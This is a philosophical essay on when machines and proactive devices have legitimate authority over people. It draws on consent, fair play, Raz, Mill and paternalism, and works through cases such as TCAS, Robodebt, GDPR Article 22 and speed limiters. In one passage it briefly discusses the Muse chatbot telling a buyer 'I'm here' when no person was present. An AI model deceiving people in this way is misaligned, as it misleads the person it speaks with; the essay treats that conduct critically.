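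One danger is that users stop noticing the difference between accepted and legitimate authority. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, examined software that helps people make decisions that could harm others. If users believe the interface is a legitimate authority, whether or not it is, it can create what she called a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets them detach themselves ethically from their own actions.

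The ordered-society argument is therefore sound only if its second premise is about legitimate authority. If people who stop at a red light keep their autonomy, it is because somebody had a right to put the light there. Philosophers have offered several explanations of where such a right could come from, and these have quite different implications for machines.

### Consent

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that nobody can come under another's political power without consent. Since very few people had expressly agreed to be governed, he added that they consent tacitly by using a government's territory, even just by travelling its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea.

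In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the American philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence counts as consent. If a chairman proposes to move a meeting and asks for objections, the board's silence is consent because the members know he wants an answer, have time to give one, and can object easily without suffering much for it. People who merely keep living in the country where they were born do not meet these conditions, so Simmons concluded that most citizens have never consented to their governments.

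The argument from consent is stronger for machines than for states, because people often do choose their machines. Nadia could have bought a refrigerator that only keeps food cold. But Locke's argument about roads resembles the modern notice that anyone who continues to use a service accepts its new terms. By Simmons's standards, such a notice does little to establish consent if the user never sees it, or if refusing would mean losing ten years of photographs. The man who wrote to Matt Robb about the keyboard had consented to even less. He thought he was writing to Robb, so he had no occasion to object to Muse.

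### Fair play

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed a source of obligation that doesn't depend on consent. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), he argued that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict them all, those who have followed the rules have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play in 1964. For example, if a valley has clean air because most households gave up burning coal, a household that enjoys the air but keeps burning coal is taking advantage of its neighbours.

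Robert Nozick objected in 1974 with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and give each person on the street a day to run it. A man who has enjoyed the broadcasts from his window does not seem to owe them a day running the system. Simmons thought the story showed that receiving benefits creates obligations only for people who willingly accept them.

This principle suits machines that work only if most people go along with them. Suppose a city's navigation system sends one driver in ten by a slower road so that the bridge doesn't clog. The drivers take turns, and over a month they all spend less time getting home. A driver who follows the system when it gives him the faster road and ignores it when it gives him the slower one treats the others unfairly, even though nobody consulted him about today's route. His obligation is to the other drivers, not to the machine or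 the company that runs it. That obligation would disappear if the company quietly spared drivers who paid for a premium subscription.

The principle of fair play doesn't support the authority of a device that serves a single household. Nobody else sacrifices anything for Nadia to have milk, so she doesn't owe anyone her cooperation with the refrigerator.

### An equal say

Thomas Christiano's account of democratic authority, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), starts from the fact that people have to live under common rules but disagree about what is fair. Each of them tends to favour rules that suit people like themselves. If they settle the matter by a process that gives everyone an equal say, all of them can see that it treats them as equals. Someone who then ignores the result puts his own judgement above everyone else's. Christiano thought a majority could not use this authority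 to take away a minority's votes or basic freedoms, because that would destroy the equality it depends on.

On this account, the traffic signal has a good claim to authority if officials who answer to elected politicians put it there, but the refrigerator's maker has no comparable claim.

The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar has extended this approach to computer systems. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he uses the title term for systems through which some people exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options will be. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) had already argued that such power must pass three tests. The people who hold it must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures and have a right to hold it. Someone could pass the first two tests and still fail the third. Lazar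 argued that the subjects of even a wise and kindly dictator have good reason to overthrow him, just because he is a dictator.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) uses the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about what people may post, as his example from the technology industry. He grants that the board's decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board exists because the company decided on its own to create it. Lazar concludes that it has no authority to govern, since that authority has to come from the community itself through democratic procedures.

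He defines governing as deciding, carrying out and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. He allows much looser standards when little is at stake or when a decision falls within someone's own sphere, so he does not want a vote on every device. For example, a woman has some power over a man who loves her hopelessly, but she needs nobody's authorisation to love someone else. Nadia's decision to automate her shopping similarly falls within her own sphere.

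The maker's position is less clear. Lazar points out that effects too small to matter to any one person can add up to a great deal of power. If a company switches a million refrigerators to low-fat butter in one update, no household loses much, but a few managers have changed what a city eats. That begins to look like public health policy, except that the managers don't have to answer to voters as a government does.

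In a commentary on Lazar's lecture, Jorgensen agreed that theories about state coercion are a poor fit for relationships of this kind, but questioned why Lazar started from those who hold the power. Starting from the people affected would probably have made it harder to overlook Robb's buyer, who lost an evening even though he belonged to no community that Muse governed.

### Raz's service conception

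Raz gave the most direct answer to Wolff. He argued, also in *The Morality of Freedom*, that authorities exist to serve the people they direct, by helping them act on reasons that they already have. His account, called the service conception, combines three theses:

- The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- The normal justification thesis explains how someone usually comes to have authority over a person. It holds when she is likely to comply better with those reasons by following the directives than by working out for herself what to do.
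- The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces some of her own reasons and is not just one more consideration to weigh against them.

Raz illustrated pre-emption with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator is supposed to consider the reasons on both sides and settle the matter. If the parties then treat the ruling as one more argument and keep disputing, going to the arbitrator was pointless.

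In 2006 he made explicit a further requirement, the independence condition. Getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding it for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better husbands than most women choose for themselves, but this would give her no authority over whom they marry.

On this view, people use their judgement to decide whom to follow and on which questions, so Wolff was mistaken to think that they give it up whenever they defer.

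#### A collision-avoidance system

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which suits Raz's test unusually well because it gives orders. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they could meet. If two aircraft are on course to collide within seconds, their devices coordinate opposite manoeuvres by radio, and one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

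Both crews already have an overwhelming reason not to collide, which satisfies the dependence thesis. They comply with that reason much better by following the device, because neither crew knows what the other will do, and two excellent pilots who each decide for themselves may both dive. The independence condition is also met, because personally choosing whether to go up or down doesn't make a pilot's life better.

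A collision over southern Germany in July 2002 shows why pre-emption matters. As a Russian airliner and a cargo jet converged near Überlingen, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS instructed them to climb. They weighed the two instructions and kept descending, while the cargo crew followed its own TCAS instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

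Pre-emption doesn't require blind obedience. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one figure in a long column is a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without adding up the column again. But a total can be wrong by thousands and still look normal. Likewise, a crew may refuse to descend when they can see a ridge just below them, but not because their own rough estimate of the other aircraft's path differs from the machine's.

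Automatic emergency braking fits the test less neatly because it gives the driver no directive to follow. We can adapt the test by asking whether drivers comply better with their reasons if they let the system act. They probably do, provided it rarely brakes for harmless objects such as carrier bags. But the adapted test leaves out Raz's point that legitimate authority works through people's own understanding of why they should follow it. A driver who understands the system and leaves it on still exercises that understanding, unlike a passenger who has never heard of it.

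#### A limit on screen time

Suppose Omar's phone locks his social apps at eleven every night. He has reasons to stop then, such as sleep and an early shift, but for years he has meant to stop and carried on until one. He will probably act on those reasons better by keeping to the limit, so for him the phone seems to pass the normal justification test. His sister puts her phone down whenever she is tired. The same limit on her phone has no authority over her, because she already acts on her reasons better without it.

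That difference is typical of Raz's account, in which authority can vary by person and by subject. This variation is hard to build into laws because they apply to everybody alike, but designers can adjust a phone for each user.

The dependence thesis is harder to satisfy. The phone only counts minutes, but Omar's reasons concern how he uses them. On the night his father goes into hospital, the phone may lock the app his family is using to share news. The limit then no longer reflects his reasons, and this is a clear mistake, which he can recognise without reconsidering his whole evening routine.

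The independence condition is even harder to apply. How to spend an evening is partly a matter of taste, and many people would rather waste some evenings than have someone else arrange them. A narrow limit that Omar chose may meet the condition, but a phone that planned his leisure to make him as rested as possible would not. Whether someone else could impose such a limit on him for his own good depends on the ethics of paternalism.

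#### Competence and standing

A philosophy that bases authority on results tends to support giving authority to machines that perform well. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Kerr and Millar (2019) suggest treating some robots as experts instead of tools, and argue that strong evidence of a robot's ability can sometimes justify giving it decision-making authority. People who rely on such an expert may be unable to check its advice, a condition that computer ethicists have called epistemic enslavement. Rooksby (2009) argued that this dependence is very common and does not automatically destroy anyone's intellectual or moral autonomy. That seems right, since airline crews can't check TCAS in the few seconds they have, and trusting it doesn't make them less autonomous.

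But competence may not be enough to give someone a *right* to direct people. Stephen Darwall objected to Raz that someone might save much better for retirement by following a financial expert's instructions, yet the expert would have no right to demand her obedience. David Estlund asked would-be rulers: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" That question has an answer in the cockpit, because aviation regulators require the device and pilots agree to the rules when they enter the profession. A phone company that locked everyone's apps at eleven would have no such answer, even if it had excellent medical evidence.

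### Decisions that nobody can follow

Estlund directed his question at rule by experts, which he called epistocracy. The argument for epistocracy is that some public decisions have better outcomes than others, and some people are better at recognising which these are, so decisions would seem more legitimate if those people made them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) noticed that the same argument works for computers, perhaps better. If an algorithm finds tax cheats more accurately than any official, the argument implies that the algorithm should choose whom to investigate.

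Danaher's word "algocracy" means a system of government organised around algorithms, which determine how far people can take part in public decisions and understand them. He used the word neutrally, since he thought such systems could have many good qualities. He was mainly worried about opacity rather than secrecy, which he considered a problem of privacy. A government could disclose every detail of a system and citizens could still be unable to follow how the system reaches its decisions, because it relies on patterns too complicated to explain in ordinary language. Officials who supervised it would have much the same difficulty.

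Danaher held that a legitimate procedure needs both good results and a decent process. If only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be justified when it made verdicts more accurate. A respectful hearing that reliably reached terrible decisions could also be justified if only process mattered. Opaque algorithms improve results but reduce participation. Danaher doubted that people could successfully resist such systems or find ways to keep up with them, at least without losing other things they value in public decisions.

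Chomanski (2022) argues in *Legitimacy and automated decisions* that governments nevertheless seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithms that neither officials nor citizens understand. Lazar's discussion of medicine helps show when those reasons are strong. Many patients would sensibly choose a more effective treatment over one that doctors can explain better. Trials can establish that the treatment works, and patients usually have good grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. Those conditions are often missing in government. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right.

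TCAS meets these conditions, since engineers can test it in millions of simulated encounters and everyone involved wants the aircraft to miss each other. Danaher's objection, which he aimed only at public decision-making, therefore has little force against TCAS. It is much stronger against an opaque system that decides who receives housing benefit.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replied to Danaher that opacity undermines a government's legitimacy because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of officials' obligations, not because it is wrong in itself. Algorithms do not seem to have obligations of that kind, so Volkov concluded that the standards people use to judge human rulers apply to algorithms with less force. That may be true if the algorithm is the ruler, but in practice officials buy, configure and run these systems, and they still have their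 obligations after they delegate the work.

### The people behind the machine

One could argue that machines never have authority. On this view, a driver who stops at a traffic light is respecting the highway authority's decision, and whether a machine may direct people depends on who installed it and what right they had to do so.

Lazar accepts most of this but thinks that some AI systems also exercise power themselves, when they make decisions that matter to people and that their designers could not foresee or control. His example is how Anthropic trained early versions of its Claude models. The company wrote a list of principles, drawn from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and had a model rank possible answers against them. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and the company gave them no order of priority, so the model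 did much of the interpreting. Lazar adds that this does not make the model morally responsible. If so, the example gives people more reason to hold the company responsible, because it released the model knowing that it could not fully predict the model's behavior.

The more serious difficulty is that the people behind a machine may have no authority to give it. Governments have largely left platforms to enforce copyright online. Platforms usually escape liability if they promptly block pirated material, so they have good reason to block too much, and their software does. Lazar argues that they are in effect rewriting copyright law, which nobody authorised them to do. Nadia's refrigerator has the same problem on a smaller scale. Her consent allowed the maker to restock her kitchen but gave it no right to sell her custom to another shop.

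Robb and Meta were behind Muse, and neither had any authority over the buyer. But they didn't need authority to reply to his messages, just as Robb wouldn't have needed it to type the replies himself. The buyer could reasonably expect what strangers generally owe each other, which includes not telling someone "I'm here" when nobody is. The ordered-society argument can't be used to condemn or excuse what happened to him, because it is about authority and nobody was exercising any.

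### What laws usually have and machines may lack

Even people with a right to direct others have to use it properly. Laws are normally public, general and open to challenge, and the people who make them have to answer for them. These features largely explain why it is tolerable to live under laws without being consulted, and a machine may have none of them.

Laws are made public almost automatically. Drivers can't keep to a speed limit they have never seen, so a government that wants them to obey has to publish it. Lazar calls this an "accidental virtue" of law. Software may lack it, because a company can program a rule into a device and get the result it wants without telling anyone. To show why publicity matters, he describes a town that appoints a hundred litter constables through a secret computer system that keeps no record. The next morning, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up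 a wrapper. She can't tell whether he is a constable, and Lazar argues that he therefore has no authority over her.

A law applies the same rule to everyone, while software can apply a different rule to each person, which makes it hard to tell whether it treats like cases alike. Software can also apply a general rule too rigidly. In *A Personal History of CMC*, Palme drew on more than thirty years of designing and using computer systems to argue that using computers to make people follow rules is dangerous. People who apply a rule know that it often shouldn't apply in full. A police officer would wave on a driver who had crossed the stop line to let an ambulance past, but a simple camera would issue a fine.

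Australia's "Robodebt" scheme lacked several of these features. The government used an automated system to find people who had been overpaid benefits, and the system spread their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first six months, then claimed benefits for the next six, when she earned nothing. Averaging would give her an income of 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so the system could treat her as overpaid for months when she had no income. Lazar reports that thousands of people received debt notices and that the errors fell hardest on those who could least afford them. In 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

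An elected government ran the scheme, so it had as good a claim to democratic authority as most traffic signals have. But that authority didn't extend to a rule that the government's own law didn't allow. To prevent such unauthorized rules, Lazar wants an audit trail from each automated decision to someone with the authority to make it, and from there back to the public. He thinks a reasonably competent person should be able to find out what rule the system applied, what evidence it used and who was responsible, without having to understand every technical detail.

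Some proactive systems already come close to this. International standards specify how TCAS must behave, every crew gets the same treatment, and investigators publish what they learn after an accident. So the ordered-society argument works for some machines and fails for others, depending more on the institutions around them than on whether they need a person's approval before acting.

### The right to contest an automated decision

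Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is an attempt to build some of these institutions. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards permits them. When organisations rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

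These exceptions fairly closely match the philosophers' accounts. Contract and explicit consent follow Locke, with something like Simmons's stricter conditions, and permission by law follows the democratic account. The drafters made no exception for a machine that simply makes better decisions than people do, which puts them on Estlund's side against the reading of Raz most favorable to machine authority.

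The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. In December 2023 it decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, since the lender didn't know and the rule wouldn't have covered SCHUFA. The court also treated the article as a general prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

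A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If the credit agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would balance her interests against the agency's. This is close to what Lazar asks for, although he thinks organisations owe explanations mainly to the whole political community and not only to the person refused.

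The word "solely" leaves an obvious way round the article, which is to have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, a Dutch appeal court found in 2023 that human involvement in some of the decisions was little more than symbolic. But courts can examine only the cases that reach them, and even a sincere reviewer has the weakness Green described.

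Much proactive computing falls outside the article. The right to contest a decision helps someone refused a loan, who can apply again next week, but not a driver whose car has already braked. The keyboard buyer would struggle to show that a wasted evening affected him as seriously as a legal decision.

The European Commission wants to loosen the rule. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that automation could then become lawful just because a company had designed its business around it. Another campaign group, Liberties, also lists automated decisions among its concerns and points to the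 scandal in the Dutch welfare system. The objection is a good one, because a company now has to show why it needs a machine to decide, but under the proposed wording it could create that need by choosing not to employ anyone who could make the decision.

The change is not yet law. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, and talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own. Until the two sides agree, the 2018 wording remains in force.

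## Whether it matters that the restriction benefits the user

Europe's rules on automated decisions mainly protect people from systems that serve somebody else, such as a lender or a phone company. Makers of proactive devices, by contrast, can often argue that the device helps the same person it restricts. When Omar's phone locks his social apps at eleven, he loses an hour of scrolling and gains an hour of sleep. Laws more often make people give something up for the sake of others. So a device that restricts people for their own good can seem easier to justify than a law imposed on them.

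The idea is appealing because nobody appears to lose anything. But the best-known principle in liberal political philosophy implies nearly the opposite.

### Mill's harm principle

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or public pressure against people only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The harm principle, as philosophers call it, applies to adults of ordinary understanding, so parents may still send a child to bed. Mill denied that it was a doctrine of selfish indifference, and he wanted people to do much more for one another's good. Under this principle, Omar's friends may advise or beg him to go to sleep, but they may not lock his phone.

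Applied to machines, the principle reverses the ranking. A government could require a device that slows cars outside a school, because it prevents harm to children. The principle does not support requiring a device that stops a competent adult from risking only his own safety, however much it benefits him.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), found two arguments behind Mill's position. The utilitarian argument is that people usually know their own interests best and care about them most, so outsiders who interfere tend to make things worse. The other is that choosing for oneself has value whatever the results. Dworkin pointed out that the utilitarian argument creates only a presumption against interference, because outsiders may sometimes do better. That possibility matters more as devices improve. A phone with years of data about Omar's sleep may predict how tired he will be tomorrow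 better than he can at midnight.

Even so, an accurate phone doesn't defeat the utilitarian argument. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes a version according to which allowing paternalism as a general policy does more harm than good in the long run. One well-designed phone may help Omar, but a general permission to restrict customers for their own good would also cover companies with worse judgement and worse motives.

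Mill did allow some interference that looks paternalistic. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so the official is helping him do what he wants. If the bridge is merely risky and the man is in his right mind, the official may only warn him. Automatic emergency braking resembles the unsafe bridge, since hardly any driver wants to hit a lorry's load. Omar's case is different because he already knows the relevant fact, the time.

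A standard objection to Mill is that almost nothing a person does affects only that person. An injured motorcyclist takes up a hospital bed, and his children may lose a parent. Mill accepted this but thought society could step in only when someone broke a definite duty to other people or put them at definite risk. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but not a man for simply being drunk. The boundary is blurred, but it still rules out the argument that a company may restrict anyone whose bad habits might eventually cost somebody money.

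LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Parry, who goes further and denies that outsiders may freely act on the benefit. He holds that people have a right to control how others use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. A neighbour needs a woman's permission to dig up her lawn and grow vegetables, even if the vegetables are for her. If Parry is right, a company that locks Omar's phone to help him sleep also needs his permission, and the benefit to his sleep can't replace it.

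### The case for paternalism

Few people fully agree with Mill. Many accept seat belt laws, and most are glad that some drugs require a prescription. Philosophers have tried to explain why such restrictions might be acceptable without also justifying official control over people's whole lives.

Dworkin compared paternalistic restrictions to insurance. Sensible people know that they are sometimes careless, tempted or short-sighted, so they would agree in advance to let others restrict them in limited ways. He put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive means that would work. But the agreement is hypothetical, so it has the same weakness as the excuse of a neighbour who takes a car and says the owner would have lent it to him. The argument also depends on what counts as sensible. A climber who accepts a serious risk of death may have thought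 harder about her life than the people who want to stop her.

He also distinguished pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which restricts others as well. A lock on Omar's phone is pure, while an app store's refusal to carry gambling apps is impure because it restricts developers in order to protect gamblers. But according to class notes on the essay from Pomona College, some impure cases have another justification, which is that people may not want to take part in a wicked contract. For that reason, a shop can refuse to sell something harmful without claiming to know what is good for its customers.

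The American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked how voluntary the dangerous choice was. His *Harm to Self* (1986) is the standard treatment of the difference between soft and hard paternalism. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* defines this difference clearly. Soft paternalism restricts conduct that concerns only the person herself and is not substantially voluntary, for example when she reaches for arsenic thinking it is sugar. Hard paternalism restricts conduct that concerns only her even when she knows what she is doing. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard, so his position is close to Mill's in the example of the official on the bridge.

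His view is attractive, but voluntariness comes in degrees, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. Feinberg demanded more of it for choices that are riskier or harder to undo. That is reasonable, but it lets anyone who disapproves of a choice raise the standard until nobody meets it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes a home in which sensors report a long visit to the bathroom and a digital assistant tells the resident to put the wine back and go to bed, or it will notify the family and the doctor. Many readers would find this outrageous if the resident were forty and perhaps acceptable if the resident were eighty. But being eighty doesn't make a choice involuntary, and the assistant's only evidence of confusion is that the resident wanted wine.

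Soft paternalism can't be extended to ordinary drivers on the grounds that technology already influences how they drive. Verbeek makes this point about influence, and FutureLearn's *A Discussion about Moralising Technology* uses it against opponents of speed cameras. But if outside influence made a choice involuntary, the wish to drive slowly would be involuntary too, and soft paternalists would have no voluntary choices left to respect.

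#### Nudges and bans

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a milder approach called libertarian paternalism. It relies on nudges, which change how options appear without forbidding any or making them much more expensive. A cafeteria has to put some food first, so its manager may as well start with the fruit. Omar's phone could turn its screen grey at eleven and still let him open whatever he liked. The argument suits software particularly well because every program has default settings that somebody has to choose.

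The law professor Gregory Mitchell replied in 2005 that libertarian paternalism was an oxymoron. Even if some arrangement is unavoidable, nobody has to choose the one the planner thinks is best for people. A real libertarian would choose the one that leaves them freest, or would help them think more clearly. For Omar, that could mean a phone that asks him once what he wants to happen at eleven. Mitchell seems right that needing a default doesn't settle which one designers should choose. However, a grey screen that Omar can dismiss in a second is a fairly small imposition, provided he knows how.

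Conly (2013), in *Against autonomy*, thought nudges were too weak because people want long and healthy lives but often choose bad ways to get them, and the worst mistakes continue despite warnings. She therefore defended outright bans, including one on cigarettes. A ban had to serve people's own long-term goals, not goals chosen by the government. It also had to work in practice, do more good than harm and be the most efficient method available. Her paternalism is therefore largely what Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, calls internal, meaning that it corrects people according to their own values.

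The main objection is that a ban restricts both the smoker who longs to quit and the one who has weighed the risks and would rather smoke. The second smoker isn't making a mistake by his own standards, so Conly has to sacrifice his goals to other people's. Devices might do better, since a phone can restrict Omar and leave his sister alone. But to do that without asking them, its maker would need to know a great deal about both and judge which of each person's conflicting wishes was the real goal. Critics have also complained that coercive paternalism insults people. Conly could reply that it isn't insulting to admit a weakness everybody has, but that means lawmakers and product managers have it too.

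None of these theories justifies a restriction simply because it benefits the person. Each requires some connection between the restriction and her own will, such as that she would have agreed to it, that she didn't really make the choice it overrides, that she can easily opt out, or that it serves a goal she already has. This raises the question of whether a restriction is acceptable if she actually chose it.

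### Who benefits and who chose

The claim that restrictions for the user's benefit are easier to justify fails to distinguish whom a restriction benefits from who chose it. A user can choose a restriction that benefits only other people, or have one imposed on her that benefits only herself. The two questions are easy to confuse because people tend to picture a helpful device as one that its user bought and switched on, and a law as something that other people imposed.

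Suppose Ines drives a car that won't go faster than 110 km/h. The limiter works the same way in all four cases.

| | Ines chose the limiter | Somebody else imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| It protects Ines | She sets it because she is afraid of crashing | The carmaker sets it because she might crash |
| It protects other people | She sets it after nearly hitting a cyclist | The government requires it to protect other road users |

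When Ines sets the limiter to protect herself, she is using a tool. Nobody has to prove that 110 km/h is good for her. Setting it to 95 for some silly reason would still be her business. The limiter acts without consulting her each time she presses the pedal, so the numbered argument implies that it is unethical, but that seems absurd when it is carrying out her own instruction.

Speeding on a public road always endangers others, so to consider a limit that the carmaker imposes only to protect her, suppose she is alone on a private test track and wants to drive at 160. If she has misread the speedometer, the limiter resembles the official at the bridge. If she knows her speed and accepts the danger, the limiter is hard paternalism, and Mill would allow only a warning. The carmaker might reply that she could have bought another car. That is a good reply if she knew about the limiter and had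 real alternatives, but in that case she did, in a sense, choose it. She would not have that choice if every carmaker installed the same limiter.

A limit that a government imposes to protect others may not benefit Ines at all, and may make her late. It is still easier to justify than the one on the test track, because the people she endangers haven't agreed to the risk. Small differences in speed matter in a town, where limits are lower. A car at 60 km/h carries 44% more energy than the same car at 50, since energy rises with the square of speed, and a pedestrian's body absorbs some of that energy in a collision. Such a limiter still has to reduce the danger enough to be worth the restriction, and whoever requires it needs the legitimate authority to do so.

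Finally, Ines may choose the limiter to protect cyclists, even though she gains nothing from it herself. Nobody has wronged her, and most people would admire her choice, but anyone who judged restrictions by their benefit to the user would have to rank this one low.

The two limiters Ines chose need hardly any justification to her. Of the two that others imposed, the one that doesn't benefit her is easier to defend. If the claim were correct, both limiters that protect her would instead be easier to justify than both that protect other people. Benefit to the user is mainly a reason for the user to accept a restriction, and a much weaker reason for anyone else to impose one.

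Real devices are often harder to classify. A limiter may come switched on from the factory, so Ines neither chose it nor turned it off. An employer may fit one partly for her safety and partly to save fuel. People can also change their minds about a restriction they once chose.

### When the later self objects

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any order to let him go. When the song begins, he orders them to untie him, and they tie him tighter. Dworkin used the story to show that people can authorise others to overrule them. The crew may ignore what Ulysses now wants because he asked them to guard against a change of mind under the Sirens' influence.

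Self-binding of this kind is fairly common, and it can work. In a trial in the Philippines, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account on the condition that they would lose the money in it unless they passed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted. But smokers who were offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't offered it.

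The Ulysses example makes self-binding look easier to defend than it often is. Ulysses predicted exactly how he would object, the Sirens' song impaired his judgement, and his crew untied him as soon as the ship had passed. Other cases lack one or more of these features.

Suppose Ines set her limiter to stop herself speeding when she is late. If she is late and angry, the limiter does what she wanted by holding her back, as the ropes did for Ulysses. But if she is overtaking and a lorry begins to move into her lane, she needs to accelerate for a reason she wasn't thinking about when she set the limit. Her earlier decision doesn't justify ignoring what she wants now. Many limiters handle this well because they let the driver override them by pressing the pedal all the way down. Drivers can abuse this override, but a limiter that cannot distinguish temptation from danger needs something like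 it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants and arranges that only his wife can revoke it. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. Years later his ideals do fade, and he asks for the land back. He is now a middle-aged man with different values, not someone drunk, enchanted or confused, and it isn't obvious why his younger self should have the final say over him. His wife is also bound by her promise, but the man she made it to now wants to release her from it.

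Ulysses' story therefore can't settle what a device should do when its user's values have changed. If Ines no longer cares much about cyclists and wants to remove the limiter she chose for their sake, she has not lost her judgement. Holding her to the old setting merely because she once chose it seems to me to go too far. The danger to cyclists would be a better reason, but it would justify the restriction by the harm principle rather than by her own choice.

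People may also owe something to those who relied on their agreement. In August 2022 the utility Xcel Energy took control of about 22,000 smart thermostats in Colorado during a heatwave to reduce the strain on the power grid. The philosopher Umbrello cites this as a case where residents could not change the temperature in their own homes. They had joined a programme that paid them to let the company adjust their air conditioning, and normally they could overrule it. The company could reasonably claim that they should keep the bargain, since it was counting on them when supplies were short. But that claim would be weak against someone who hadn't realised that they couldn't overrule the company in an emergency, and it would have no force against someone whose health was in danger from the heat.

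Mill thought there was a limit to how far people should be able to bind themselves. He would not let them sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choices. Britain's online gambling scheme, GAMSTOP, stays well within that limit. It lets people shut themselves out of licensed gambling websites for six months, one year or five years. They cannot cancel early, but they can return when the period ends, so they can overrule a later urge to gamble without binding themselves for life.

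### Technology paternalism and the last word

Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, examined what happens when a machine "knows best". Their subject was ubiquitous computing, the plan to build small computers into everyday objects. They defined technology paternalism as machines acting on their own in ways that the objects' owners cannot control or overrule. One of their examples was a car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt. They thought technology paternalism went beyond ordinary paternalism because a machine carries it out and because its coded rules can become absolute (quoted in Nova, 2008, *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*).

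Taken literally, the definition is too broad, since a lift that breaks down and traps its owner also acts in a way the owner can't overrule. A device is paternalistic only when somebody claims it is acting for the user's good. The definition is also too narrow because it mentions only owners, and a care home resident may own none of the equipment that watches and restricts her.

#### Who the real patron is

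Spiekermann and Pallas did not think a machine could be the real patron, since it only follows rules that people have given it. They suggested that the patron might be engineers, marketers or regulators. It matters who the patron is because these people have their own interests. *Ubiquitous technologies, cultural logics and paternalism in industrial workplaces* (Kinder, Ball and Busby, 2007) reports Spiekermann and Pallas's point that a company may install a protective device mainly to reduce what it would have to pay after an accident. The worker may still benefit, but the company would presumably lose interest in the device if the law on compensation changed.

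In 2024, a German campaign gave technology paternalism a BigBrotherAward, a negative prize, and the award speech shows how easily people mistake who a restriction benefits. Tangens (2024), in *Technology Paternalism*, complained that the doors of new German trains beep at more than 70 decibels, supposedly for the passengers' own good. But by Tangens's account, the railway was applying European rules meant to help people with impaired sight. Sighted passengers were putting up with noise for somebody else's benefit, which is not paternalism. Tangens also made the better complaint that the noise doesn't help. A representative of blind people in Switzerland said that blind people become disoriented when the whole station beeps, and the rules require only five decibels above the surroundings.

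Tangens thought the most dangerous technology paternalism was the kind that is convenient and hardly noticeable, such as a phone assistant that picks a restaurant without showing the alternatives. If the restaurant has paid for the recommendation, though, "paternalism" is too generous a term, because paternalism is meant to benefit the person it restricts, and this recommendation serves the restaurant.

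#### The right to overrule

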